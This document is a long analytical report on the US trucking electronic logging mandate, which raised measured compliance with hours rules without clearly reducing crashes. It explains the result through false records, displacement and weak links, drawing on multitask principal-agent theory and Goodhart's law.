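# When Oversight Raises Measured Compliance but Not Safety: The Trucking Logging Mandate and Its Lessons for AI

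## How an oversight instrument is supposed to reduce harm

Truck drivers broke the limits on working hours less often after the US government made millions of them record their hours on electronic logging devices (ELDs), which connect to the engine and register when the truck is moving. But Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, found that crashes at small trucking firms did not fall relative to those at large ones, and that drivers for the small firms appear to have sped and driven unsafely in other ways more often.

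An ELD is an oversight instrument, which is a log, audit, inspection, monitor or test that somebody uses to check whether others follow a rule. Other examples are pollution inspections, surgical checklists and the automatic records that companies keep of what their AI systems do. They are all supposed to reduce harm in the same way. Somebody writes a rule, such as a limit on driving hours, and the instrument produces a record of behaviour. People who expect trouble if the record shows a breach change what they do, so drivers stop and sleep sooner. That change in behaviour then reduces a harm, in this case crashes caused by tired drivers. The rule exists to reduce this harm, but the instrument can do so only indirectly, by producing a record that leads people to change their behaviour.

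Regulators know about this gap between compliance and outcomes. In a report on environmental enforcement in ten countries, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, treated better behaviour by regulated firms as an intermediate outcome and better environmental conditions as the final one. A separate OECD framework for evaluating regulations after they take effect has different tests for compliance (process), performance (output) and function (outcome), so a rule can pass the first test and fail the last.

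In this report, *measured compliance* is how often people appear to follow the rule in the instrument's own records, and the *target outcome* is the harm the rule is meant to reduce.

### Three ways the chain breaks

The record may be wrong. In a case that came to light in 1989, a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography students the answers to a statewide test of basic skills to improve her own performance rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, mention her in a footnote on the distortions that testing can cause. Such a score is a *false record*, one that shows compliance, or in her case learning, that did not happen.

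With *displacement*, the record is accurate and the monitored behaviour improves, but an unmonitored behaviour gets worse. For example, a driver who can no longer extend the working day may drive faster to cover the same distance. Scott and colleagues took the idea from criminology, where "offense displacement" describes offenders who respond to pressure on one kind of offence by committing more of another.

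An oversight instrument can also fail because of a *weak link* between the behaviour it regulates and the harm it is meant to reduce. Even if everybody follows the rule and nobody compensates by doing something worse, the harm stays roughly the same because the behaviour caused little of it. For example, a limit on driving hours cannot prevent many crashes if fatigue causes few of them.

### An accounting identity

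A little bookkeeping shows how the three failures differ:

change in harm = *a* × (true change in the monitored behaviour) + *b* × (change in unmonitored behaviour)

Each behaviour is a count of bad acts, for example violations of the hours limit for the first and acts of speeding for the second. Then *a* is the harm that one more hours violation adds, and *b* is the harm that one more act of speeding adds. The instrument measures only the *reported* change in hours violations, which equals the true change when the record is honest and complete. It does not measure either coefficient or any part of the second term.

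When a record is false, the reported change in the first term differs from the true change. Displacement means that the second term rises while the first falls. A weak link means that *a* is small.

The table below applies the identity to a made-up trucking firm. In every row, the log records 40 fewer hours violations than before. Each act of speeding adds 0.2 crashes, and each hours violation adds 0.1 except in the last row.

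| Case | Reported change in hours violations | True change | Change in speeding | *a* | Change in crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain works | −40 | −40 | 0 | 0.1 | −4 |
| False record | −40 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Displacement | −40 | −40 | +20 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Weak link | −40 | −40 | 0 | 0.005 | −0.2 |

A regulator who looks only at the log cannot tell these firms apart, and a better log would not always help. To catch the false record, the regulator needs a back-check, which is a second, independent measurement of a random sample of what the log reported. The regulator can detect displacement only with data on speeding, which the log does not collect, and a weak link only with data on crashes.

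Speeding is twice as dangerous as an hours violation in this example, so one new speeding offence for every two hours violations prevented is enough to cancel the gain in the displacement row. The more dangerous the unmonitored behaviour is, the smaller the increase needed to offset an improvement.

The identity describes only the changes that the instrument causes, with everything else that affects crashes held fixed, including the weather, the traffic and above all *exposure*, the amount of activity over which one counts the harm. A firm whose trucks drive fewer miles will have fewer crashes, whatever is in its logs. The coefficients are also averages. Driving ten minutes over the limit and driving through the night may each count as one violation, so if the mild violations disappear first, harm falls by less than the average *a* would suggest.

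### Why people shift their effort: the multitask model

The identity does not explain why unmonitored behaviour should get worse when monitoring tightens. The standard explanation is Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a principal who wants work done and an agent who does it. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression.

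The version with one measured task goes as follows.

1. The agent chooses how much effort to put into two tasks, *t*₁ (basic skills) and *t*₂ (higher-order thinking). The effort has a private cost C(*t*₁, *t*₂) to the agent and brings the principal a benefit B(*t*₁, *t*₂).
2. The principal observes only a noisy signal of the first task, *x* = *t*₁ + error. No signal of the second task exists.
3. The principal pays a wage of α*x* + β. The fixed part is β, and α is the reward for each unit of measured performance, so α is the strength of the incentive.
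4. The agent adds effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it earns. On the first task that point comes where the marginal cost equals α. The second task earns nothing extra, so the agent stops where its marginal cost is zero.
5. The principal now raises α, and the agent puts more effort into the first task. If the tasks are *substitutes*, this makes each further unit of effort on the second task more costly, because the agent has only so much time and attention. The agent therefore cuts back on the second task until its marginal cost is zero again.

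An agent who stops at zero marginal cost in step 4 still does some work, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work willingly. For example, they assume that teachers would teach some higher-order thinking without a bonus for it. The model depends on this assumption because the incentive does harm by drawing effort away from work the agent was already doing willingly.

How much effort moves? Write C₁₂ for the amount by which one more unit of effort on the first task raises the marginal cost of the second, and C₂₂ for the amount by which the second task raises its own marginal cost. For each extra unit of measured effort the agent then gives up C₁₂/C₂₂ units of unmeasured effort. If B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the principal of one more unit of each, the principal's gain from an extra unit of measured effort is

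B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

Suppose the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is one half. If a unit of higher-order teaching is worth more than two units of basic-skills teaching, the expression is negative, so a stronger incentive raises test scores but lowers the total value of the teacher's work. This is the displacement row of the table, with B₁ and B₂ in place of *a* and *b*.

The full formula for the best incentive divides that same expression by a term that grows with the noise in the signal and with the agent's dislike of risk:

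α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + *r*σ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

Here σ² is the variance of the error, *r* is the agent's risk aversion, and C₁₁ is the counterpart of C₂₂ for the first task. Because σ² appears only in the denominator, even a perfectly accurate measure, with σ² equal to zero, leaves the numerator unchanged. If the numerator is negative, rewarding the measured task is a bad idea however accurate the measure is. This may be the paper's most useful result for oversight. A log that is harder to falsify reduces false records, but it does not fix displacement and may well make it worse, because drivers now face penalties they could once avoid with false entries.

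Holmstrom and Milgrom also work out an extreme case, in which the two tasks draw on a single pool of attention and the unmeasured one is indispensable. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without these. Any bonus for finishing on time then draws all of the contractor's attention to speed. The best contract therefore pays a fixed sum with no bonus, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

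This reasoning assumes that the tasks are substitutes. When they are *complements*, C₁₂ is negative, meaning that effort on the first task makes the second easier. A stronger incentive on the measured task then also increases effort on the unmeasured one, and the best α is higher than it would be if the tasks did not interact. For example, a driver who has slept may find it easier to be patient in traffic, in which case a log of working hours would improve safety by more than its records suggest. The University of Arkansas, in *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, notes that earlier studies of workplace monitoring had found positive spillovers of this kind, and that the trucking study is among the few to look at a negative one. Whether two behaviours are substitutes or complements depends on the job, and has to be investigated for each one.

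Holmstrom and Milgrom's own evidence is suggestive at best. They point out, for instance, that manufacturers seldom pay by the piece, and that those who do often monitor quality closely as well. That fits the model, but also fits other explanations. The model also describes an employer who sets the whole wage, whereas a regulator only adds a penalty to what the worker already earns. A driver who earns more by covering more miles has a positive reason to speed, which is a stronger incentive than the absence of a reward for careful driving.

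Besides weakening the incentive, the principal can restrict the competing activity directly. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that organisations rely heavily on such restrictions where performance is hard to measure. The principal can also divide the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A school, for example, could have different teachers for basic skills and for higher-order thinking. A trucking firm cannot divide the work this way, because the driver decides both how long to drive and how fast.

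### Goodhart, Campbell and decoupling

Goodhart's law and Campbell's law describe similar problems more generally. Goodhart's law, which Charles Goodhart put forward in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975, reprinted 1984), a paper on British monetary policy, holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. Campbell's law, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will distort the processes it is meant to monitor.

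Campbell's law covers false records and displacement. Goodhart's law has more to do with why a regulator might overestimate the coefficient *a*. As Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, a regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Suppose that, before any mandate, the drivers who kept to the hours limit were mostly careful people who also kept their distance and checked their brakes. Drivers with fewer violations would then have fewer crashes. If a mandate forces everyone to keep to the limit, the careless drivers will comply without becoming careful, and most of the association will vanish.

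Manheim and Garrabrant would class this as "metric manipulation", in which a regulator sets the metric directly without changing anything that tied it to the goal. Their example is a teacher who changes the students' grades. The label covers both a forged record and an honest but useless one. The identity is helpful because it separates the two.

Neither law is an argument against having targets. Goodhart advised on the 1989 New Zealand legislation that began modern inflation targeting, as the essay *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* points out.

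Sociologists who study organisations make a similar distinction. They long used "decoupling" to mean a gap between policy and practice, in which an organisation adopts a rule to satisfy outsiders and carries on as before. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that this usage hides a second gap, between means and ends, in which the organisation follows the rule but doing so does little for the goal. Where an instrument demands proof of compliance, the first gap can persist only if the record is false. The second gap is the weak link between compliance and the goal. Displacement fits neither description well, because the practice does serve the goal but something else undoes the benefit.

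Bromley and Powell consider the gap between means and ends the more common and consequential of the two. They base this judgement on a review of existing research, not a count of cases, but their reasoning is plausible. Pressure for accountability and transparency has made it harder for organisations to ignore their own policies, so more of them now follow those policies, even in areas where nobody can easily tell whether they work. Bromley and Powell expect such organisations to become more complex internally, reform themselves constantly and often divert resources from their core goals. On that account, a weak link between means and ends wastes effort as well as failing to deliver the benefit, because the people who keep the records and prepare for the audits could have been working on the harm itself.

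## What the trucking logging mandate changed and what it did not

Federal rules have limited US truck drivers' hours since the 1930s. When the logging mandate began in 2017, a driver who had taken ten hours off could drive for up to 11 hours, all within 14 hours of starting work. Time spent loading, refuelling and waiting at a warehouse counted towards the 14 hours. Drivers also had a weekly limit of 60 or 70 hours on duty, depending on whether their firm operated every day. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), an agency of the US Department of Transportation, sets these hours-of-service rules. Officers check drivers' logs at millions of roadside inspections a year.

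A driver's log was traditionally a sheet of paper with hand-drawn lines for the hours spent driving, doing other work and resting. An officer could compare the sheet with receipts or delivery papers, but nothing on it came from the truck, so a driver who had driven for 13 hours could write down 11. An ELD makes that harder because it takes the driving time from the engine. It cannot register what the driver does while the truck is parked, so its log is good evidence of when the truck moved but much weaker evidence that the driver rested. For that reason FMCSA (2015), in the rule that created the mandate, required firms to keep up to eight supporting documents for each driver's day, such as bills of lading and expense receipts.

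The mandate took two attempts. FMCSA published a rule on electronic recorders in April 2010, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 2011, chiefly because the agency had not addressed the risk that firms would use the recorders to harass drivers. The judges also noted that FMCSA had not estimated the safety benefit of the recorders already in use. Congress then passed a law requiring a mandate, and FMCSA issued a new rule in December 2015. Most drivers had to have an electronic logging device (ELD) by 18 December 2017. Trucks built before model year 2000 were exempt, as were drivers who needed a log on no more than eight days in any 30. Firms with an older type of automatic recorder could keep using it until December 2019. Officers enforced the rule lightly until 1 April 2018, when strict enforcement began, with higher penalties for driving without a device.

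### The forecast, and a study that seemed to support it

FMCSA expected the mandate to prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. It valued that benefit at $572 million a year, against total costs of $1.84 billion. The expected benefits exceeded the costs only because the agency also expected firms and drivers to save $2.44 billion a year in paperwork. Obeying the hours limits accounted for $790 million of the costs, more than the agency's value for all the crashes avoided. Officials therefore knew that the device would reduce valuable working time.

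The forecast was in line with the largest study then available. FMCSA's *Evaluating the Potential Safety Benefits of Electronic Hours-of-Service Recorders* (2014), by Hickman and colleagues at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, compared trucks with and without electronic recorders, using trucking firms' crash files and mileage from 2008 to 2012. The data covered 11 firms, 15.6 billion miles and 82,943 crashes. The researchers excluded a twelfth firm because it had tended to put the recorders in new drivers' trucks, which would have biased the comparison. After they adjusted for the year, the firm, the type of route and other safety equipment such as collision warnings, trucks with recorders had 11.7% fewer crashes per mile and about half as many hours-of-service violations.

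The results vary a good deal between types of crash, which the headline figure does not show. In the table, a ratio below 1 means fewer crashes per mile with a recorder, and the interval is the range of ratios that fits the data reasonably well.

| Type of crash | Number | Ratio, with recorder to without | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82,943 | 0.88 | 0.86 to 0.90 |
| Preventable | 39,522 | 0.95 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
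| Federally recordable | 8,926 | 0.99 | 0.92 to 1.06 |
| Fatigue-related | 987 | 0.99 | 0.80 to 1.22 |

Federally recordable crashes, the serious ones in which somebody dies or needs medical treatment away from the scene, or a vehicle needs a tow, were about as common with a recorder as without. The same was true of fatigue-related crashes, which a limit on working hours ought to prevent. Hickman and colleagues attributed both results to small numbers. That explanation is reasonable for fatigue-related crashes, since the data are consistent with anything from 20% fewer to 22% more, and the company files did not show how long the driver had slept. It is less convincing for recordable crashes. The interval for those crashes excludes any reduction larger than 8%, so the 11.7% reduction cannot have applied to them, and most of the apparent benefit must lie in minor crashes.

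Todd Spencer, executive vice president of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents drivers who own their trucks, made a related objection in Heavy Duty Trucking's *OOIDA Refutes Recent Electronic Logging Device Study* (2014). He said the study's conclusion rested on every type of crash except those the devices could prevent. Hickman and colleagues had counted fatigue-related crashes separately, but Spencer was right that these did not account for the result.

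Six of the firms had recorders in only some of their trucks. At three of them, the trucks with recorders had a lower crash rate than those without, and at the other three they had a higher one. One firm, which accounted for 41% of all the crashes, had 5.3 crashes per million miles with recorders and 7.9 without. Another had 6.7 with and 3.7 without. These raw rates don't account for changes over the five years, but the spread suggests that recorders were far from the only difference between the two sets of trucks.

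It is also hard to predict a mandate's effects from this study because most of the 11 firms were large, and those with recorders had chosen to buy them. Large firms have managers who can read the logs and speak to drivers whose hours look wrong. The mandate mainly forced small firms to change, and a driver who runs a one-truck business has no such manager. Hickman and colleagues warned that their sample might not represent the whole industry and recommended a further study of small and medium-sized firms.

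### Using large carriers as a comparison

The mandate made such a study possible. *Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2019), the working paper that became their 2021 article, combined data on roadside inspections and every federally recordable crash between 1 January 2017 and 1 September 2018. The data included about four million inspections of 224,878 carriers (trucking firms), according to *Study*, an account of the working paper in the trade magazine Overdrive.

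A plain comparison of crashes before and after December 2017 would confuse the mandate with everything else that changed, from the weather to the amount of freight on the road. The researchers therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which removes shared changes by means of a second group. Many of the largest carriers had installed electronic logs years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. Small carriers had mostly waited. In its simplest form the calculation is

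effect of the mandate = (% change at small carriers) − (% change at large carriers)

For example, if crashes fell by 6% at small carriers and by 2% at large ones, the mandate's estimated effect under this method would be a fall of four percentage points. This assumes the other two points would have happened anyway.

The calculation depends on the assumption that crashes in the two groups would have changed by the same percentage without the mandate, which economists call "parallel trends". A snowstorm that raised both groups' crashes by a tenth would not bias the calculation, but a freight boom that sent extra work mainly to small carriers would. Researchers cannot check the assumption directly because they cannot observe 2018 without the mandate.

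The comparison group was also small. The University of Arkansas says it had eight large carriers. Lockridge (2022), in *ELD Mandate*, an article based partly on an interview with Balthrop, says it had seven, some of which had used the devices since the early 2000s. A change at one or two of these firms, such as a new safety programme, could shift the baseline for all the other carriers.

### Violations fell

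The mandate raised measured compliance substantially and quickly. Before it, officers found hours violations in 6% of inspections. That share fell to 3.8% under light enforcement, according to Supply Chain Dive, and to 2.9% under strict enforcement, according to Overdrive. (Supply Chain Dive gives 2.5% for the strict period.) The often-quoted 51.7% drop covers the whole change from 6% to 2.9%. Between light and strict enforcement, the share fell by only about a quarter.

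Nearly all of the improvement came from small firms, as one would expect if the mandate caused it. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the three researchers' MHL News article for logistics managers, breaks the figures down by firm size. Independent owner-operators, who drive their own trucks, had violations in 10.6% of inspections before the mandate, 8.0% under light enforcement and 6.0% under strict enforcement, a 43% drop overall. Overdrive reports that the rate at larger carriers fell only from 0.85% to 0.75%, since there was little left to improve. The owner-operators' rate then levelled off at between 5% and 6%. Scott and his co-authors suggest that inspections are so infrequent that some drivers still find it worth breaking the rules.

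It is harder to judge how much of this reflects extra rest. The researchers counted violations they considered intentional, which include a false or missing log as well as driving past the daily limit. A device that writes the log automatically eliminates many missing logs whether or not drivers sleep longer. Balthrop told Lockridge that most hours citations before the mandate had been for "form and manner", meaning mistakes in how the driver filled in the log, and that these had virtually disappeared. Any count that includes such mistakes overstates the change in working hours.

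*The Electronic Logging Devices Oversight Report to Congress* (FMCSA, 2023) gives a narrower count, covering only violations of the limits on driving time, the working day and the working week. Officers found at least one in 1.19% of inspections in December 2017 and in about 0.77% in December 2021, a fall of roughly a third. FMCSA rewrote the hours rules in September 2020, so the mandate may not explain the whole fall. But electronic logs also make extra hours easier to detect, which by itself should have raised the recorded rate. The fall is therefore good evidence that drivers kept to the limits more often.

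### Crashes did not

The carriers in the sample averaged 1,717 crashes a week before the mandate, 1,912 during light enforcement and 1,703 during strict enforcement. The mandate probably did not cause the rise during light enforcement, or at least not most of it, because that period ran from mid-December to the end of March, when roads are at their worst. The figures for before the mandate and during strict enforcement are not quite comparable either, since the first covers nearly a whole year and the second only April to August.

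Overdrive gives the weekly averages by carrier size and the change in citations for unsafe driving, which includes speeding, improper lane changes and following too closely.

| Trucks in fleet | Weekly crashes before the mandate | Weekly crashes, strict enforcement | Change in crashes | Change in unsafe-driving citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (owner-operators) | 154 | 160 | +4% | +35% |
| 2 to 6 | 242 | 247 | +2% | +17.5% |
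| 7 to 20 | 254 | 261 | +3% | +11% |
| 21 to 100 | 373 | 369 | −1% | +14% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 374 | 361 | −3% | +6% |
| 1,001 or more | 244 | 240 | −2% | +12% |

Crashes rose slightly in the three smallest groups of carriers and fell slightly in the three largest. If the mandate had prevented many crashes, they should have fallen most at the top of the table, where compliance improved most. Carriers with 20 trucks or fewer had 18 more crashes a week, but would have had about 76 fewer if an 11.7% reduction had carried over to them.

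This result is mostly consistent with Hickman and colleagues' findings, though it appears to contradict them. Scott and colleagues counted only federally recordable crashes, and Hickman and colleagues had also found almost no difference in those. Electronic logs made no visible difference to serious crashes in either study, even though one covered voluntary users at large firms and the other covered reluctant users at small firms. The mandate might still have prevented minor crashes, which the federal data exclude.

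Accounts of the research have become more definite over time about an increase in crashes. In the working paper, the researchers reported no statistically significant evidence of a reduction at small carriers, which is compatible with a modest fall, no change or a modest rise. In the 2021 article, Scott and colleagues said that small firms' crashes may have increased. The University of Arkansas later presented the increase as a finding in a press release headlined *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*, which gave a rise of 11.6% for owner-operators and 9% for carriers with two to 20 trucks.

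The 11.6% increase comes from comparing average weekly crashes in the same months of 2017 and 2018, as the researchers explain in MHL News, and is not an estimate of the mandate's effect. The comparison accounts for the seasons, but it includes the bad winter months of light enforcement and does not adjust for the number of small carriers or how far they drove. For the same owner-operators, crashes rose 4% from the whole pre-mandate period to the period of strict enforcement. A figure that nearly triples when the periods compared change is a poor basis for saying that the mandate caused crashes. The researchers' more cautious conclusion is that small carriers did not improve relative to large ones and may have got worse. They say this holds after they account for freight volumes, carrier registrations and inspections.

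### What the study could have detected

The forecast benefit was small. At 1,717 crashes a week, the carriers in the sample would have about 89,000 crashes a year, and the forecast reduction of 1,844 is roughly 2% of that. The weekly average moved by 11% between one period and the next, so a 2% improvement would not be visible in the national totals. The fact that those totals stayed flat is almost no evidence for or against the forecast.

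Comparing small carriers with large ones is a better test, because a hard winter affects both and the benefit should be concentrated at the small ones. If all 1,844 avoided crashes would have come from carriers with 20 trucks or fewer, which is a generous assumption, their crashes would fall by about 5.5%. In the table, crashes rose 2.8% at these carriers and fell 1.6% at the largest ones, so the simple difference-in-differences result is a rise of 4.4 percentage points.

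The MHL News article gives no confidence interval, but a rough margin of error can be estimated from the weekly averages. Crash counts vary by chance even when driving doesn't change. With about 50 weeks of data before the mandate and 22 under strict enforcement, chance variation alone gives the 4.4% increase a margin of about four percentage points either way. By this estimate, a 5.5% fall is well outside the plausible range.

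The true margin is wider because bad weeks tend to cluster, the seasons compared do not match, and the researchers' own comparison group was only seven or eight firms, not every carrier with more than 1,000 trucks. The expected benefit may also have been smaller. If medium-sized firms with up to 1,000 trucks shared in it, the expected fall would be about 2.5%, which a study of this size could easily miss. The data are therefore strong evidence against a reduction of 10% or more in serious crashes at small carriers, but only weak evidence against the much smaller reduction that FMCSA had forecast.

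#### Missing miles

Chance is not the worst problem. Overdrive pointed out that the study had no figures for miles driven, either by the trucks or by the other motorists around them. The number of crashes is the number of miles multiplied by the number of crashes per mile, so for small changes

% change in crashes ≈ % change in miles + % change in crashes per mile

The researchers observed crashes, not crashes per mile, which is the measure of safety here. For a 5.5% fall in crashes per mile to appear as a 4.4% rise in crashes, small carriers' miles would have had to grow about 10% relative to large carriers' miles. That would be a big shift in so short a time, but a smaller one could still mean that crashes rose while crashes per mile did not change.

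The researchers tried to account for this with the Cass freight index, which tracks total shipments, and the federal register of carriers. Neither is a good substitute for mileage, because the index doesn't separate small firms' freight from large firms' and the register doesn't record how far each truck went. The error could also run the other way. If the stricter logs left owner-operators with less driving time and they covered fewer miles, a flat number of crashes would mean that crashes per mile had risen.

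ELDs were already recording the missing figures, because they log miles as well as hours. But for privacy reasons, Congress allowed the Department of Transportation to use ELD information only to enforce safety rules, and FMCSA does not keep the log from an inspection unless officers find a violation. The mandate therefore created a detailed record of exposure for most of the industry, but the agency could not use it to find out whether the mandate worked.

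#### Crashes that were not the driver's fault

Overdrive also objected that the study counted every crash, including those that other motorists caused. Limiting truckers' hours will not prevent a car from running into a truck, so including such crashes makes any effect harder to detect.

Leaving out crashes that were not the trucker's fault would create a different problem, because the available records of fault are biased. Lockridge describes another study by Scott and Balthrop, on an FMCSA programme that lets carriers contest their responsibility for a crash. One-truck carriers disputed 23 of their 15,935 crashes, or 0.1%. Carriers with more than 5,000 trucks disputed 763 of 8,291, or 9.2%. Few owner-operators have the time or staff for such paperwork. Counting only at-fault crashes made large firms look 25% safer than independent drivers but did not improve predictions of future crashes.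 Counting all crashes was therefore probably the better choice for comparing small carriers with large ones.

Other critics said the study should have looked at fatigue-related crashes. Balthrop replied that these are hard to measure, and that looking at them alone would miss drivers who hurry because the device shows them running out of time. A mandate could reduce fatigue-related crashes and increase speeding-related ones, so only the total number of crashes shows whether people are safer. But a small reduction in fatigue-related crashes is harder to detect in that total.

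### The dispute over speeding

Because crash counts are so noisy, Balthrop puts more weight on citations for unsafe driving. The increase at owner-operators is much too large to be chance, though its size depends on the comparison. Citations rose 35%, from 268 a week over the whole pre-mandate period to 362 under strict enforcement. MHL News reports a 43% rise, from 248 a week between January and early September 2017 to 356 in the same part of 2018. The University of Arkansas summary of the published article gives 26% for single-truck carriers. Citations rose in every size group, including by 12% at the largest carriers, so some of the increase was common to the whole industry. The 26% figure may be what remains after allowing for that.

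Scott told FreightWaves that speeding tickets had gone up "for the smaller guys" because they were trying to make up for lost productivity (*Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*).

Steve Bryan, the chief executive of the data firm Vigillo, disagreed. He told the trade magazine CCJ that speeding violations across the industry showed a "very dramatic decrease" in the eight months after 1 April 2018, compared with the eight months before. He said this was because firms often buy ELDs as part of a larger system that also reports a truck's speed to the office, and drivers slow down when the office can see their speed. He did not dispute the findings on crashes.

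Both sides could be right, because they measured different things. Bryan's "before" period began in August 2017, so the mandate was already in force for three and a half of its eight months. If drivers started to speed when the devices arrived in December, Bryan would have counted much of that speeding as part of the baseline. His figures also cover the whole industry, in which large fleets do much of the driving. They count only speeding, while the researchers included other kinds of unsafe driving. His explanation applies best to firms that have an office, since an owner-operator who buys a basic ELD has no manager to watch the speed readings. Speeding may therefore have fallen at large fleets and risen among independents, although in the researchers' data unsafe-driving citations rose at large fleets too. CCJ reports no numbers from Bryan's analysis and no breakdown by size of carrier,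 so the disagreement remains unresolved.

Another weakness of citations as evidence about driving is that they depend on officers as well as drivers. In its report to Congress, FMCSA notes that officers need less time to read an electronic log than a handwritten one, which leaves them more time for other safety matters. If they spent some of that time writing citations, citations would rise even if nobody drove faster. The rise would also be largest at small carriers, since those were the firms switching from paper. The researchers accounted for the number of inspections in their crash analysis, but that would not correct for officers finding more violations at each inspection. This seems unlikely to explain an increase of a third or more, but it may explain part of it. The case for displacement is therefore good but circumstantial. Citations rose when displacement would predict, and most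 steeply among the drivers it would predict, but no one has shown directly how much faster those drivers went.

### The government's verdict and the record on deaths

In 2021 Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to report on the cost and effectiveness of ELDs. The report, which FMCSA delivered in April 2023, does not estimate their effect on crashes. Its section on effectiveness gives the fall in violations and then states that better compliance reduces the risk of fatigue-related crashes, which is the assumption behind the mandate rather than evidence for it.

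The agency concludes that "confounding factors" after the mandate took full effect make it difficult to separate out the effect of each on safety. It lists the new hours rules of September 2020, the suspension of hours limits for certain loads during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a new national database of drivers' drug and alcohol violations. This is a fair description of the data from 2020 onwards, but it does not explain why the agency published no analysis of 2018 and 2019, before any of the three could have had much influence. The same report states that what FMCSA knows of the costs and benefits "aligns with" its 2015 estimates. Those estimates include the 1,844 crashes, and the agency cannot know whether that part was right if it cannot isolate the effect on safety.

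John Gallagher reported in FreightWaves' *DOT* that a month earlier FMCSA had declined to comment on whether the rule had improved safety. He also cited agency data showing that the share of drivers with speeding violations rose from 4.45% in 2018 to 5.07% through 2023. Those data begin after the mandate took effect, so they cannot settle the argument with Vigillo.

Critics of the mandate have often cited the national death toll instead. Land Line's *Truck fatalities highest in 30 years in first full year of ELD mandate* reports that fatal crashes involving large trucks rose 1.1% in 2018, while all road deaths fell 2.4%. But Overdrive's *ELDs innocent until proven guilty as highway killers* notes that deaths in large-truck crashes rose less than 1% in 2018, after rising almost 5% the year before. The same national data can thus be used to argue that trucks became more dangerous under the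 mandate or that the rise in deaths nearly stopped. Longer comparisons are also open to more than one reading. Overdrive's *ELDs and highway safety* (2022) found that crashes with deaths or injuries rose in the four years after the mandate, but those years include the pandemic.

At least one later study, Elking's *Efficacy of Electronic Monitoring* (2022), used a comparison group. It applied difference-in-differences to road deaths before and after the mandate, and found that the mandate had not reduced them and may have increased the overall fatality rate. This agrees with the research on crashes and makes a large life-saving effect less plausible. But it provides little evidence about the effect officials had promised, which was 26 lives saved a year. Hickman and colleagues count 3,608 fatal crashes involving commercial vehicles in 2011, so 26 lives would be well under 1% of the deaths,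 and the number of deaths varies by more than that from year to year for reasons unrelated to logbooks.

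## Why truck crashes did not fall, and how logs came to be falsified

Serious crashes at small carriers did not fall much after the mandate. Displacement, a weak link and false records could each help explain why, and more than one may have contributed.

### Unpaid waiting and the pressure to speed

Most long-distance drivers who haul full truckloads earn a set sum for each load, usually based on distance. According to the National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024), these drivers can earn more by covering more miles within the legal hours. They also spend a lot of time waiting at docks while workers load or unload the truck, and few firms pay them for it. The industry calls any wait beyond the usual two hours "detention". Dunn and colleagues (2014), cited in the report, estimated that detention occurred at one stop in ten and lasted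 1.4 hours on average. Truckload drivers were nearly five times as likely to face it as drivers for companies that carry their own goods.

Detention uses up the 14-hour working day. Suppose a driver plans to drive the full 11 hours at an average of 60 miles an hour, which is 660 miles. Loading takes two hours, but the driver also has to wait three more at the dock. That leaves nine hours, enough for 540 miles, so the driver loses the pay for 120 miles. Covering all 660 would require an average of 73 miles an hour. With a paper log, the driver could have stayed at 60, finished two hours late and falsified the log to hide it. The ELD makes falsifying the log much harder, but it does not prevent speeding.

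Some drivers' schedules left them with this choice long before the mandate. In studies from 1995 and 2003 that the committee reviews, Beilock estimated that 33% to 43% of long-distance drivers leaving Florida with produce or in refrigerated trucks would have to break the speed limit to arrive on time if they obeyed the hours rules. For these drivers, obeying the hours limit and the speed limit were substitutes in Holmstrom and Milgrom's sense. In a 2010 national survey, 15% of long-distance drivers said they often received unrealistic delivery schedules, and these drivers were 7.5 times as likely as the rest to say they often drove more than 10 miles an hour over the limit. The survey cannot show that the schedules caused the speeding, since firms that set unrealistic schedules may also attract drivers who don't mind speeding.

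Karen Levy, who studies workplace surveillance at Cornell University, blames the devices for making the timekeeping rules more rigid. In *Labor Under Many Eyes*, a summary of her book *Data Driven*, she writes that truckers and analysts agree that drivers speed to compensate. She also cites an industry survey in which 78% of drivers said they had felt more pressure since the mandate to drive when they thought it better to stop. Levy warns that the survey was not representative, and drivers who resent the device have a reason to complain about it. But the complaint makes sense, because the 14-hour clock generally keeps running during a nap, so a driver who pulls over when drowsy gives up driving time later in the day. If the device discourages such breaks, it could make some drivers more tired even as it shortens their day.

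Levy also argues that the loss of dignity under surveillance has pushed out experienced drivers, who tend to have the best safety records, and that less capable beginners have replaced them. New drivers crash more often in their first year, according to research the committee cites. But Levy gives no figures for how many veterans left because of the device, and a change in the workforce would probably build up over years, so it is a poor explanation for what happened to crashes in the first nine months.

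#### How far pay explains the result

Large truckload carriers also pay by the mile and have high turnover, but the committee found that they have lower rates of violations and crashes than smaller carriers. Pay by the mile therefore cannot be the whole explanation. One possible reason for the difference is that a large carrier has more customers and more drivers, so a dispatcher can give an urgent load to a driver who has enough hours left. An owner-operator who loses three hours at a dock has no other driver to take the load.

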